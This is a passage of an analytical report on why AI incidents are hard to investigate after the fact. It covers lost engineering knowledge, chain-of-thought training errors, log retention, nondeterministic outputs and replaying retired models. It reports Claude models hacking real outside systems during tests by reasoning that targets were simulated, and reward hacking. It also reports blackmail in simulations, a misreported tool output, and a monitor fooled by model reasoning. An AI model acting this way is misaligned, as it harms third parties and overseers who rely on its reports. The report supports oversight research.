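Abandoned work is documented even less. Anthropic's (2025) risk report on Claude Opus 4 mentions an unsuccessful small-scale attempt to fine-tune the model for a test of whether it could carry out a hidden task unnoticed. A later team would want to know whether the method was wrong or the researchers had stopped too early. Anthropic also chose not to try to stop Claude from leaking evidence of wrongdoing in simulated tests, because it had not analysed the root cause enough to justify a fix. Without that explanation, a reader might conclude that Anthropic approved of the leaks.

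Finally, testers notice oddities and do not pursue them. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card describes how staff trying out the model reported hundreds of observations, partly through informal channels. Staff also looked for tests on which later versions of the model did clearly worse than earlier ones, and found eight among about 200. They could explain six, but the other two concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and after a "cursory investigation" staff attributed the drops to harmless variation. That may well be right, but if the model later failed at something similar, an investigator would need to know what staff had ruled out.

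A written note about an oddity can be very useful later. An early checkpoint of Opus 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because its training data included published transcripts from Anthropic's research on deception. Anthropic described this in a system card. When an early version of Opus 4.6 started referring to instructions from "Jones Foods", a name that would have baffled anyone who didn't know this history, staff could recognise it as a fictional company from the same research.

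Most of this is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could write down but haven't. Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" argues that the most important knowledge about a piece of software can't be fully written down.

### Naur's "theory" of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

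Naur's first example concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different machine. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and access to the first group for advice. Even so, it proposed several major additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. The first group spotted the mistakes instantly and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

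The other example is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at individual sites had the documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly got stuck on problems that the first group could easily solve.

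Naur thought that programmers know more than their documents contain in three ways. They can say which part of the world each piece of the program deals with, explain why each piece is the way it is, and see how to fit in a new requirement. The last ability depends on noticing that the requirement resembles something the program already does. Naur believed that nobody could write rules for spotting such resemblances, just as nobody could for recognising a face or the taste of a wine. If he was right, better notes would preserve only part of what the programmers know.

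In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can acquire the theory by working closely with those who have it, but Naur called rebuilding it from documentation alone "strictly impossible". He expected that in practice somebody would remember something. Even so, he warned that a revival would be expensive and might produce a different theory from the original, so the new team would do better to write a new program. That advice doesn't help an investigator, because a new program would not explain what the old one did.

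The evidence for this is thin. Naur ran no controlled experiments, though he criticised advocates of programming methods for the same omission, and his two cases came from his own experience or from people he had talked to. The compiler case is still hard to dismiss, because the second group had good reason to read the documentation carefully and missed what was in it.

### Knowledge loss at three software companies

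Later research describes in more detail what happens when programmers leave. For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice* (2021), Martin Robillard, a computer scientist at McGill University, interviewed 27 developers and managers. Seventeen worked in a department of a multinational that maintains business software, and the rest at two small companies. He asked them about times when they had needed information that only a few colleagues had, or that people had lost or forgotten. He collected 41 such situations and classified each departure as sudden or expected, permanent or temporary, and complete or partial.

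He found that employees leaving did not always cause knowledge loss, which also happened when they stayed at the company. One retired developer used his free time to write down what his successors needed to know, but developers who had moved to another team sometimes remembered nothing. A software architect said that if he emailed a colleague about a feature from ten years earlier, the colleague would reply, "what are you talking about?" At one of the small companies, a client cut a project from four full-time developers to eight hours' work a month, and the developers then realised they had forgotten things they had never documented.

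The people who remained often could not tell whether a program was working as its designers intended. If a customer complained about a feature, the code showed what the feature did, but perhaps only its designer knew whether it was supposed to do that. A good design document could answer the question, and some participants had seen one fully replace the expert. But most described documents that were missing, out of date or hard to find. One developer reported that when a colleague left, the company deleted his files, including recordings he had made to explain his work. Another participant had kept notes on a program but struggled to understand them, having never had to run it alone.

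In the best handover in the study, an executive asked a departing colleague to pick out the relevant code changes and explain them step by step, and the team then used those changes as a model for later work.

Robillard recruited participants through personal contacts and analysed the interviews himself. He asked all 27 to check his findings. Nine replied, and eight of them agreed that his account of departures matched their experience. The study is therefore good evidence of how companies lose knowledge, but not of how often they do. Robillard also cites Audris Mockus, who found that customers were more likely to report software defects when people had recently left the organisation.

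### How far this applies to a model

Naur's argument applies well to the software that trains a model, because somebody had to decide what each part was for. *Programming as Theory Building* (2016), a blog post that borrows Naur's title, describes his ideas as directly relevant to most research software, and training code is research software.

No engineer ever knew why a particular weight has its value, so that knowledge cannot be lost when engineers leave. Naur's fault-finders could explain an unexpected reaction from their system because they knew how it worked, but a model's builders may be as surprised as anyone else. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff saw it exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. They were concerned but unsure what this would mean in real use, and they did not know how risky the model was when they first deployed it inside the company. They had all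 the records and could ask each other, but like the workers who made Fogbank, they had no explanation to pass on.

The builders do have a partial theory of which parts of training caused which behaviour. Anthropic believes, for example, that Claude models learned from pretraining to resort to blackmail in some simulated emergencies, and that post-training failed to suppress this behaviour. Its staff needed several months to develop a remedy. An investigator would save a lot of time by starting from beliefs like this one, but would still have to test them.

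Robillard's findings carry over more directly, because they concern people and companies, and AI laboratories also move staff between projects. The main difference is that after the knowledge had gone, his participants could usually work out what the code did by reading it and running it step by step, though this took some long days. Nobody can read billions of weights in this way. If the model's weights still exist, an investigator can ask it as many questions as they like, but the answers show how it behaves, not what its builders were trying to do.

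### Anthropic's correction about Opus 4

Within months, a laboratory can lose track of how it trained a model, even if few of its staff leave. In 2025, Anthropic had to correct what it had told outside reviewers about Claude Opus 4, which it had released that May.

The reviewers wanted to know whether the reward signal had affected the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that researchers check for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out while still misbehaving. An investigator who does not know about the penalty could wrongly take the absence of suspicious reasoning as evidence that an incident had an innocent cause.

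METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began its official review of Anthropic's risk report on 20 August 2025. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR first gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that Opus 4 had received no negative reward for writing about scheming, deception or similar misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Anthropic answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

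In the final version, Anthropic says training probably discouraged both Opus 4 and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It blames "internal miscommunications" that became clear only when METR asked its questions.

Anthropic found the evidence once it looked, but whoever answered the checklist did not have it. Anthropic had no strict policy against this kind of training pressure, so an engineer who applied some may have had no reason to mention it.

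METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It managed to speak to only one before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistency between that person's beliefs and the checklist. The request for details, rather than the interview, exposed the problem. Investigators should therefore be cautious about relying on interviews about an older model, because an honest employee may repeat what everyone at the company believes.

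The correction did not change METR's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 was low. But it strengthened one of METR's objections, that the model might have learned to keep misaligned goals out of its reasoning. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) says the review process supported training changes meant to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

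### The same fault in three later models

The new practice did not prevent further mistakes. In December 2025, after releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the model's system card to clarify that it was still not training on the chain of thought. The February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 disclosed that a technical error had let the model's reasoning affect the reward signal in fewer than 0.01 per cent of training episodes, all of which involved a simulated user asking for long reports on topics related to misuse.

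In April, Anthropic disclosed in its report on Mythos Preview that, because of another error, reward code had been able to see the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of that model's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks involved graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of STEM problems. The same error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the figure in the February system card covered only one of the two errors in Opus 4.6's training. Between the two disclosures, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for a review of Opus 4.6 that METR (2026) completed in March. Even a company that answers such questions fully can share only what it has found out about itself.

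This happened without anyone having to forget anything. The training code determined what each reward function had access to, so anyone could have checked. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an outside critique, speculates that many groups were building environments at the same time and that nobody was responsible for making sure all of them hid the chain of thought.

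Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that a check of 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8 per cent of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have only about a 1 in 100 chance of finding the smaller error, at 0.01 per cent of episodes. But an inspector who had not been told that reward code must not receive the reasoning could miss even the larger error. Redwood Research also proposes an automatic test, in which engineers alter only the chain of thought and see whether the score changes. It estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching such faults would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

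Redwood Research qualifies its critique by noting that Anthropic's case for the safety of these models did not depend much on the chain of thought. It thinks the company takes more care over the things the case does depend on, and it doubts that these accidents are the main reason Claude models leave out some of their reasoning. Anthropic does not know how much the larger error affected Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets.

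The training of one model can also affect later ones. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to some whose training discouraged harmful content in their reasoning. Finding out why Mythos Preview leaves something out of its chain of thought may therefore require the training records of models that Anthropic has already retired. A laboratory that keeps such records can check them later, as OpenAI did when it scanned its past runs for the same kind of exposure.

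### How long people and models stay

GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 21 months, and Sam Nelson's parents sued two years after the model launched. By then, some of the people who trained it may have left OpenAI.

Suppose that a fifth of a laboratory's engineers leave each year. After two years, 64 per cent of the people who trained a model are still there. If only one person knew the reason for a decision, there is a 36 per cent chance that person has left by the time of a lawsuit like the Nelsons'. If three people knew and each decides independently whether to leave, the chance of losing all three is under 5 per cent. Colleagues' decisions are often linked, however, and a whole team may leave to found a company. Even so, a laboratory can greatly reduce the risk by making sure that more than one person knows the reason for a decision.

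Developers who stay also lose knowledge of their earlier work. Robillard's developers forgot their old projects while working for the same employer. Anthropic releases new models in quick succession. Opus 4 was its most capable model when Bowman and colleagues began drafting their risk report in the summer of 2025. By the time they published it in October, the company had released Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.5 followed in November, Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in April. An engineer who stayed could have worked on several of these models before Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 in August 2026, and might well confuse a decision about one with a decision about another.

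### When AI agents write the code

AI agents now write much of the code that laboratories use to train new models. Anthropic reports that it uses Mythos Preview heavily for coding and data generation, and also uses it in research and in training other models. Using AI this way could make the reasons behind a training run much easier to recover, or it could leave nobody who understands them.

Transcripts of AI agents' work may preserve some of this knowledge. A human engineer who tries five settings may record only the one they keep. An agent doing the same work produces a log of its instructions, the commands it ran, the error messages it received and the reasons it gave for trying something else. The log captures, without extra effort, the sort of relational knowledge that people fail to write down. Anthropic already automatically monitors most internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent,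 so at least some of these logs pass through a system that could keep them.

The stated reasons are less reliable than the logged actions. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. In one test of Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 for a calculation, but the model reported that the tool had returned the correct answer, 491. A reader would need the full transcript to catch this, because the model's summary alone would not show the tool's actual output. The training errors are also relevant, because Anthropic's staff have used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview for coding, and the reasons these models give for their code come from a chain of thought that reward signals may have shaped.

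The amount of text is another difficulty. To review Opus 4.6's behaviour during training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts, more than people could have read, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarise and rate them. An investigator may face a similar number of coding transcripts and have to rely on a newer model to find the relevant ones.

Naur would have worried more about the engineers. If an agent writes a reward function and a person approves it after a quick look, the program may never have a human owner who can explain it. Naur would have called such a program dead from the start, however well it ran. Redwood Research fears that handing development to AI systems will make errors like the exposed chain of thought more common. It argues that these systems mostly try to do well on things that training might check, so they could miss such errors.

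An agent can answer questions about code and often propose a sensible change to it, which is much of what Naur required of someone with a theory of the program. But an agent that reads the code a year later has to reconstruct the reasons behind it, unless someone has given it the original transcript. It may give a convincing reason that played no part in the original decision. The model that wrote the code may also have been retired by then.

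Transcripts are therefore likely to improve the record of what a team tried and what went wrong, if the laboratory keeps them in full. They are much less likely to show why a person accepted the result, because an engineer can read an agent's proposal, decide that it is good enough and click to approve it without recording a reason. Robillard's executive got a better record by asking a departing colleague to explain the important changes. A laboratory could likewise ask engineers why they approved an agent's work while they still remember.

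## Running a retired model again

When the people who trained a model have left or forgotten why they made their choices, an investigator may still be able to run the model. A developer that has kept the weight files can load them and ask the user's question again, whereas US nuclear weapons designers could not explode their devices after 1992, and nobody could bring a Pioneer probe back to a laboratory. The model's new answer is informative only if the rest of the system matches what the user had, and much of that system may have changed or disappeared.

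### What a re-enactment needs

Ezell and colleagues group the information an investigator would want into three categories. Activity logs hold the prompts, anything the agent read from outside, its reasoning, its actions and the traffic between parts of the scaffolding. System documentation and access includes change logs, run settings and the model itself. Tool information includes each tool's version and state. They also match each item to the types of causes it could reveal. User prompts and tool details can help identify only contextual factors, whereas the model's reasoning, its actions, the run settings and access to the model can help identify system, contextual and cognitive causes.

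A re-run needs the complete input, the same model version and the same runtime environment. The table breaks these down and adds the tokenizer and the prompt format, which Ezell and colleagues do not list separately.

| What must survive | What it does | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Determine the probability of each next token | A neighbouring version under the same product name may behave differently |
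| Tokenizer | Splits text into the tokens the model was trained on | The same words reach the model as different numbers |
| Prompt format | Marks where the system prompt ends and the user's turn begins | The model may continue the user's text when it should answer it |
| System prompt | Gives the developer's standing instructions | The model follows different rules from those in force at the time |
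| Sampling settings | Control how randomly the software picks each token | A rare answer becomes more or less common |
| Filters | Block or replace some inputs and outputs | The investigator sees replies that the user never saw |
| Tools and their state | Supply search results, files and accounts | An agent meets a different situation and acts differently |
| Logged inputs | Record what the user typed and what the system had stored about them | The investigator has to guess the question |

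Tools are often the hardest item to recover, because many belong to other companies and change without notice. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers record a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. Even a full log can leave gaps. If an agent works through a browser, the log may consist of screenshots, which may not show that the user agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Only the user can supply some details, such as which software libraries were on their computer.

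### How long the logs last

In August 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Writing that month, Ezell and colleagues suggested that developers keep complete logs for a similar initial period, and longer if an investigation began.

The default retention periods have hardly changed. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. It keeps conversations for up to two years if its classifiers flag them as breaking its usage policy, and for five years if the user sent feedback about them. A customer who reports a bug this way therefore preserves the evidence about sixty times longer than the default. OpenAI keeps its API monitoring logs for up to 30 days, unless it needs them longer to comply with the law or prevent harm. Both companies also let approved customers choose zero data retention,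 under which the developer normally keeps no prompts or answers.

Claude app users can keep their conversations, but according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if a user deletes one, the company removes its own copy within 30 days. Someone who deletes an upsetting exchange therefore has at most a month to change their mind.

Retention rules for the most capable models have become stricter. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required even customers with zero retention to accept 30 days of storage to use its Mythos-class models (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*). Anthropic wants to catch misuse that shows up only across many requests, such as an attacker sending hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt. OpenAI is trying to do the same without storing the text itself. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that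 checks for risks across several interactions and is compatible with zero retention.

Keeping logs for thirty days is very short for explaining a harm, though it may be long enough to spot an attack in progress. Sam Nelson used ChatGPT, which these API terms do not cover, but if his last conversations had gone through the API under the default terms, OpenAI's logs of them would have expired about eleven months before his parents sued.

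### Why the same input can give different answers

Even with every item in the table, a re-run may not reproduce the original answer. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature. A high temperature spreads the probability over many tokens, and a low one concentrates it on the token with the highest score. At temperature zero, the software always takes the top token, so identical inputs should produce identical outputs.

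A model run at temperature zero often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports 80 different answers from a Qwen3 model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

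The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines showed that the variation does not come mainly from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as engineers commonly believed, since a graphics chip that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result each time.

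The order of the additions changes because of other users' requests. A server handles many requests together in a batch, and the routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for large and small batches. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Usually the effect is too small to matter, but if two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one ranks higher. Every later token depends on which one is chosen, so two runs of the same prompt then diverge.

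Thinking Machines wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The kernels were slower. In a test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. An investigator could accept the delay, and could then be sure that any difference between two re-runs came from something they had changed. But the new kernels cannot recover the original answer if the developer served the model with ordinary ones, because nobody would normally log the size of each batch. The arithmetic can also differ between types of chip and versions of the software, so running old weights on new machines may produce a different token where two were almost equally likely.

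### How many re-runs are enough

Since one re-run proves little, the useful question is how often the model behaves as it did in the incident. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To see it at least once with probability *c*, an investigator needs

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

An investigator needs 53 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 5.5 per cent of runs, a rate Anthropic measured in one of the experiments described below. Someone who stopped after ten runs would have a 57 per cent chance of missing it. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs requires 2,995 runs for the same 95 per cent chance. For rare behaviours, the number of runs needed is about 3/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the behaviour occurring in a single run. By the same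 rule, if 100 runs show nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

These numbers put outsiders at a disadvantage. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 100,000, a service that receives a million such prompts will give about ten dangerous answers, but an investigator would need roughly 300,000 re-runs to see at least one with the same confidence. The formula also assumes that the re-runs have the same *p* as the original system. If the investigator has the wrong system prompt, every re-run shares the error, and more re-runs give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

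### Faults outside the weights

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the decline to three bugs in its infrastructure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and made the system choose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, so such faults can arise in more places.

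The status notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) give dates for two of the bugs. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and got worse in its final week. The other affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Three days after first reporting this, Anthropic added that the bug had also affected Opus 3.

Anthropic retired Opus 3 four months later. Anyone who now reran a conversation from that period with the model's weights on a healthy server might find nothing wrong and conclude that the user exaggerated. To avoid this mistake, they would need the status notices or, better, a record of which server handled the request.

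A second case shows that even a careful replay can miss a fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, explains a month of complaints about the company's coding agent. In March, Anthropic reduced the agent's default amount of reasoning. Later that month it introduced a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and in April it added a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. At first, neither staff use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems. The API was unaffected, so an outsider testing the same models through it would have found nothing either.

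The bug is the most instructive of the three. Anthropic meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour. Instead, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, and the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had started. If an investigator fed the complete saved conversation back to the model, this would restore the reasoning that the bug had removed, and the model might then behave well. A log is therefore most useful if it records the input that reached the model after the surrounding software had altered it. Ezell and colleagues' advice to log each component's inputs and outputs separately would capture this input.

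Anthropic needed more than a week to find that bug, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. The company found the effect of the system-prompt instruction by removing lines from the prompt and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. Anyone repeating that work a year later would need the exact prompt from a four-day period.

### What developers have promised to keep

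In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic extended its promise to keep the weights of publicly released models to include any model it puts to significant internal use from then on. It wants to be able to make past models available again. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to store the transcript with the company's analysis of the deployment. For an incident investigation, the analysis is likely to be more useful than the interview because, unlike the model, the staff who write it may have been present when people chose the training data.

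The commitment covers weights but does not mention the software, settings or hardware needed to run them as they ran before. The obvious explanation is cost. Storing weights is cheap compared with keeping models publicly available, and Anthropic says the cost of doing that is roughly proportional to the number of models it serves.

Claude Opus 3 is the exception. Anthropic has kept it running since its retirement for all paying users of the Claude app and for API customers who ask, though it has not promised to do the same for every later model. Researchers can still query Opus 3 directly, but the system prompt, filters and servers used with the 2024 weights may have changed since an incident.

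OpenAI's offer to arrange dedicated capacity for some developers after a shutdown could also keep an old model running, but it depends on a private agreement. Published weights avoid that dependence. Thinking Machines could run its experiments without anyone's permission because Alibaba had released the Qwen3 weights for download, and anyone with a copy can keep using it whatever Alibaba does. However, a downloaded copy does not include the system prompts and filters of a company that offered the model as a service.

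It is also unclear whether Anthropic's promise covers the many training checkpoints the company never releases, or the prototypes researchers build for limited use. Two of the four models in the company's most serious published investigation were unreleased checkpoints or prototypes.

### Anthropic's assessment of four incidents

In 2026, four Claude models broke into outside organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July, and a much longer assessment with a different explanation in September. The company had the transcripts, the models and the people who had trained them, so the investigation gives a good idea of what re-running a model can achieve under favourable conditions.

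The company first had to find the incidents. Its July search covered 141,006 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. To save time, it used an AI agent for the search, which missed a group of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and among them was a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

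Staff found the January incident seven months later and could study it only because the company had stored the transcript. A customer's API log from January would normally have expired by early March. A model used to read an older model's transcripts may also miss incidents. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the worst incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. The wider search did find that incident again, though.

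### From the first explanation to the second

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It concluded that the models had believed the statement in their prompts that there was no internet access, because their reasoning often described the real internet as a simulation. It was also encouraged that its newest model, an internal research prototype, had stopped once it recognised a real company.

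By September, Anthropic thought it had been wrong to make such strong claims, based on what the models wrote, about what they believed. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, supported this explanation only weakly. Most of the evidence came from running the models again.

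The main method was resampling. Staff cut a transcript at a chosen action, changed a detail, and let the model continue from there many times. For longer continuations, a Claude model supplied the tools' replies, and another model judged what happened. The table shows how often each model carried on. The definition of carrying on varies between experiments, so only the two figures within each row are comparable.

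| Model | Change to the transcript | Carried on without the change | Carried on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Clues that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the task's limits immediately before | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Research prototype | Invented name in place of the real company's | 94.5% | 100% |
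| Research prototype | Reasoning that begins by stating the target is real | 94.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Public record showing a long-established business | About 69% | About 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Notice that access is not permitted | About 69% | About 23% |

The prototype's results make the July account much less encouraging. When staff replayed the moment at which it had stopped, for up to ten actions at a time, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of re-runs. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent chance of stopping, it would probably still have stopped within about 130 actions. But if its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely, and Anthropic does not know which is more likely. A reader of the original transcript alone could not have known whether the stop was a reliable safeguard or luck.

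The clues raised the share of re-runs in which Mythos 5 noted that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model acted just as often. This is strong evidence against the July explanation, because a model that acted only out of a mistaken belief should have acted less often as the belief weakened. When a line in the tool's output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 avoided the original route, though in 22 per cent of those re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, and its behaviour depended on whether it had permission. The three similar-looking incidents therefore had different triggers, and replaying only one of them would have misled investigators about the others.

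Anthropic staff also questioned the models by inserting a message at some point in the transcript, as if a person had interrupted, asking whether the systems were real or whether anyone might be harmed. Investigators cannot return a retired engineer to the moment of a decision and repeat a question in different words. The answers varied with the wording, however. Normally, 13 per cent of Mythos 5's answers acknowledged possible harm, compared with 27 per cent when the question described the reply as a private note. Opus 4.7's answers claimed authorisation 75 per cent of the time, but when staff asked who had granted it, the answers always acknowledged that it had none.

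A more convincing test did not depend on the model's account of itself. Staff showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison is slightly unfair, since staff directly asked only the copies whether the evidence was real. But the original had called the evidence simulated 72 per cent of the time, so the cases where it gave no view explain only part of the gap.

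Anthropic still trusts the models' written reasoning and answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This preference is odd, since the same kind of evidence misled Anthropic in July. Resampling also has weaknesses. For example, it imitates the tools imperfectly, and harmful actions already in the transcript influence the results. The most reliable results come from comparisons in which staff changed one thing and kept the same model, starting point and grader.

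### Why a successor cannot stand in for the original

If a developer has deleted or withheld a retired model, testing its successor instead could mislead investigators, as Anthropic's results show. In re-runs from one point, the prototype stopped in 5.5 per cent of cases, Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 14 per cent, Mythos 5 in under 1 per cent, and the six other models in none. In re-runs from the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself to its plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. An investigator who had only Opus 5 would have concluded that the incident could hardly have happened.

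Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had concluded, this time correctly, that its surroundings were in some way fake. Repeating the test against real companies would be irresponsible, so a re-enactment of this kind can never fully show how the model would behave if the danger were real.

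### The search for a root cause

Anthropic searched its released models and training data, back to the Claude 4 series of 2025, for the source of the biased reasoning. It found no single root cause. Milder forms, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes in the five models it checked. They did not become more common during training, which suggests that the rewards were not directly reinforcing them.

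Anthropic identified one decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse, and now considers it a mistake. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which included tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when an obstacle was legitimate. Anthropic released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy.

To test the idea, staff returned to a checkpoint saved midway through reinforcement learning and retrained it with a wider range of such tasks. The checkpoint had averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The retrained model averaged 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. The experiment needed the intermediate checkpoint, which a promise to keep released models does not cover. It also needed someone who knew that the choice between the two versions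 had been close, which the released weights do not show.

Staff examined the January incident less deeply. It involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic still had and could question. Staff said they did not resample it because they had found the incident much later than the others and because the model was older and trained on a significantly different mix of tasks. The explanation for the newer models does not fit this one well. The model never described its surroundings as simulated, and it tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. Anthropic considered the case less worrying than the other three and chose to focus more on how its newest models would have behaved.

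## Tracing a behaviour to its cause in the training records

Anthropic could rerun its models as often as it liked, but it found no single root cause for their biased reasoning. OpenAI did find the cause of a less serious problem, its models' new habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. In April 2026 the company explained how its staff had traced the habit to a reward signal, mainly by searching records of past training and use.

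### How OpenAI traced the goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. No test score had collapsed and no training metric had jumped to indicate which change was responsible. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include both words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Neither rise seemed especially alarming at the time.

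With GPT-5.4, a few months later, users and staff noticed a bigger increase. Staff found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many as other responses did. If the model had picked up an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities. Staff therefore suspected that the cause was the training that taught the model to adopt a personality.

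The next step depended on stored rollouts, the records of a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. Because the model attempts the same task many times, staff could compare attempts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with attempts at the same task that did not, with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs containing either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined.

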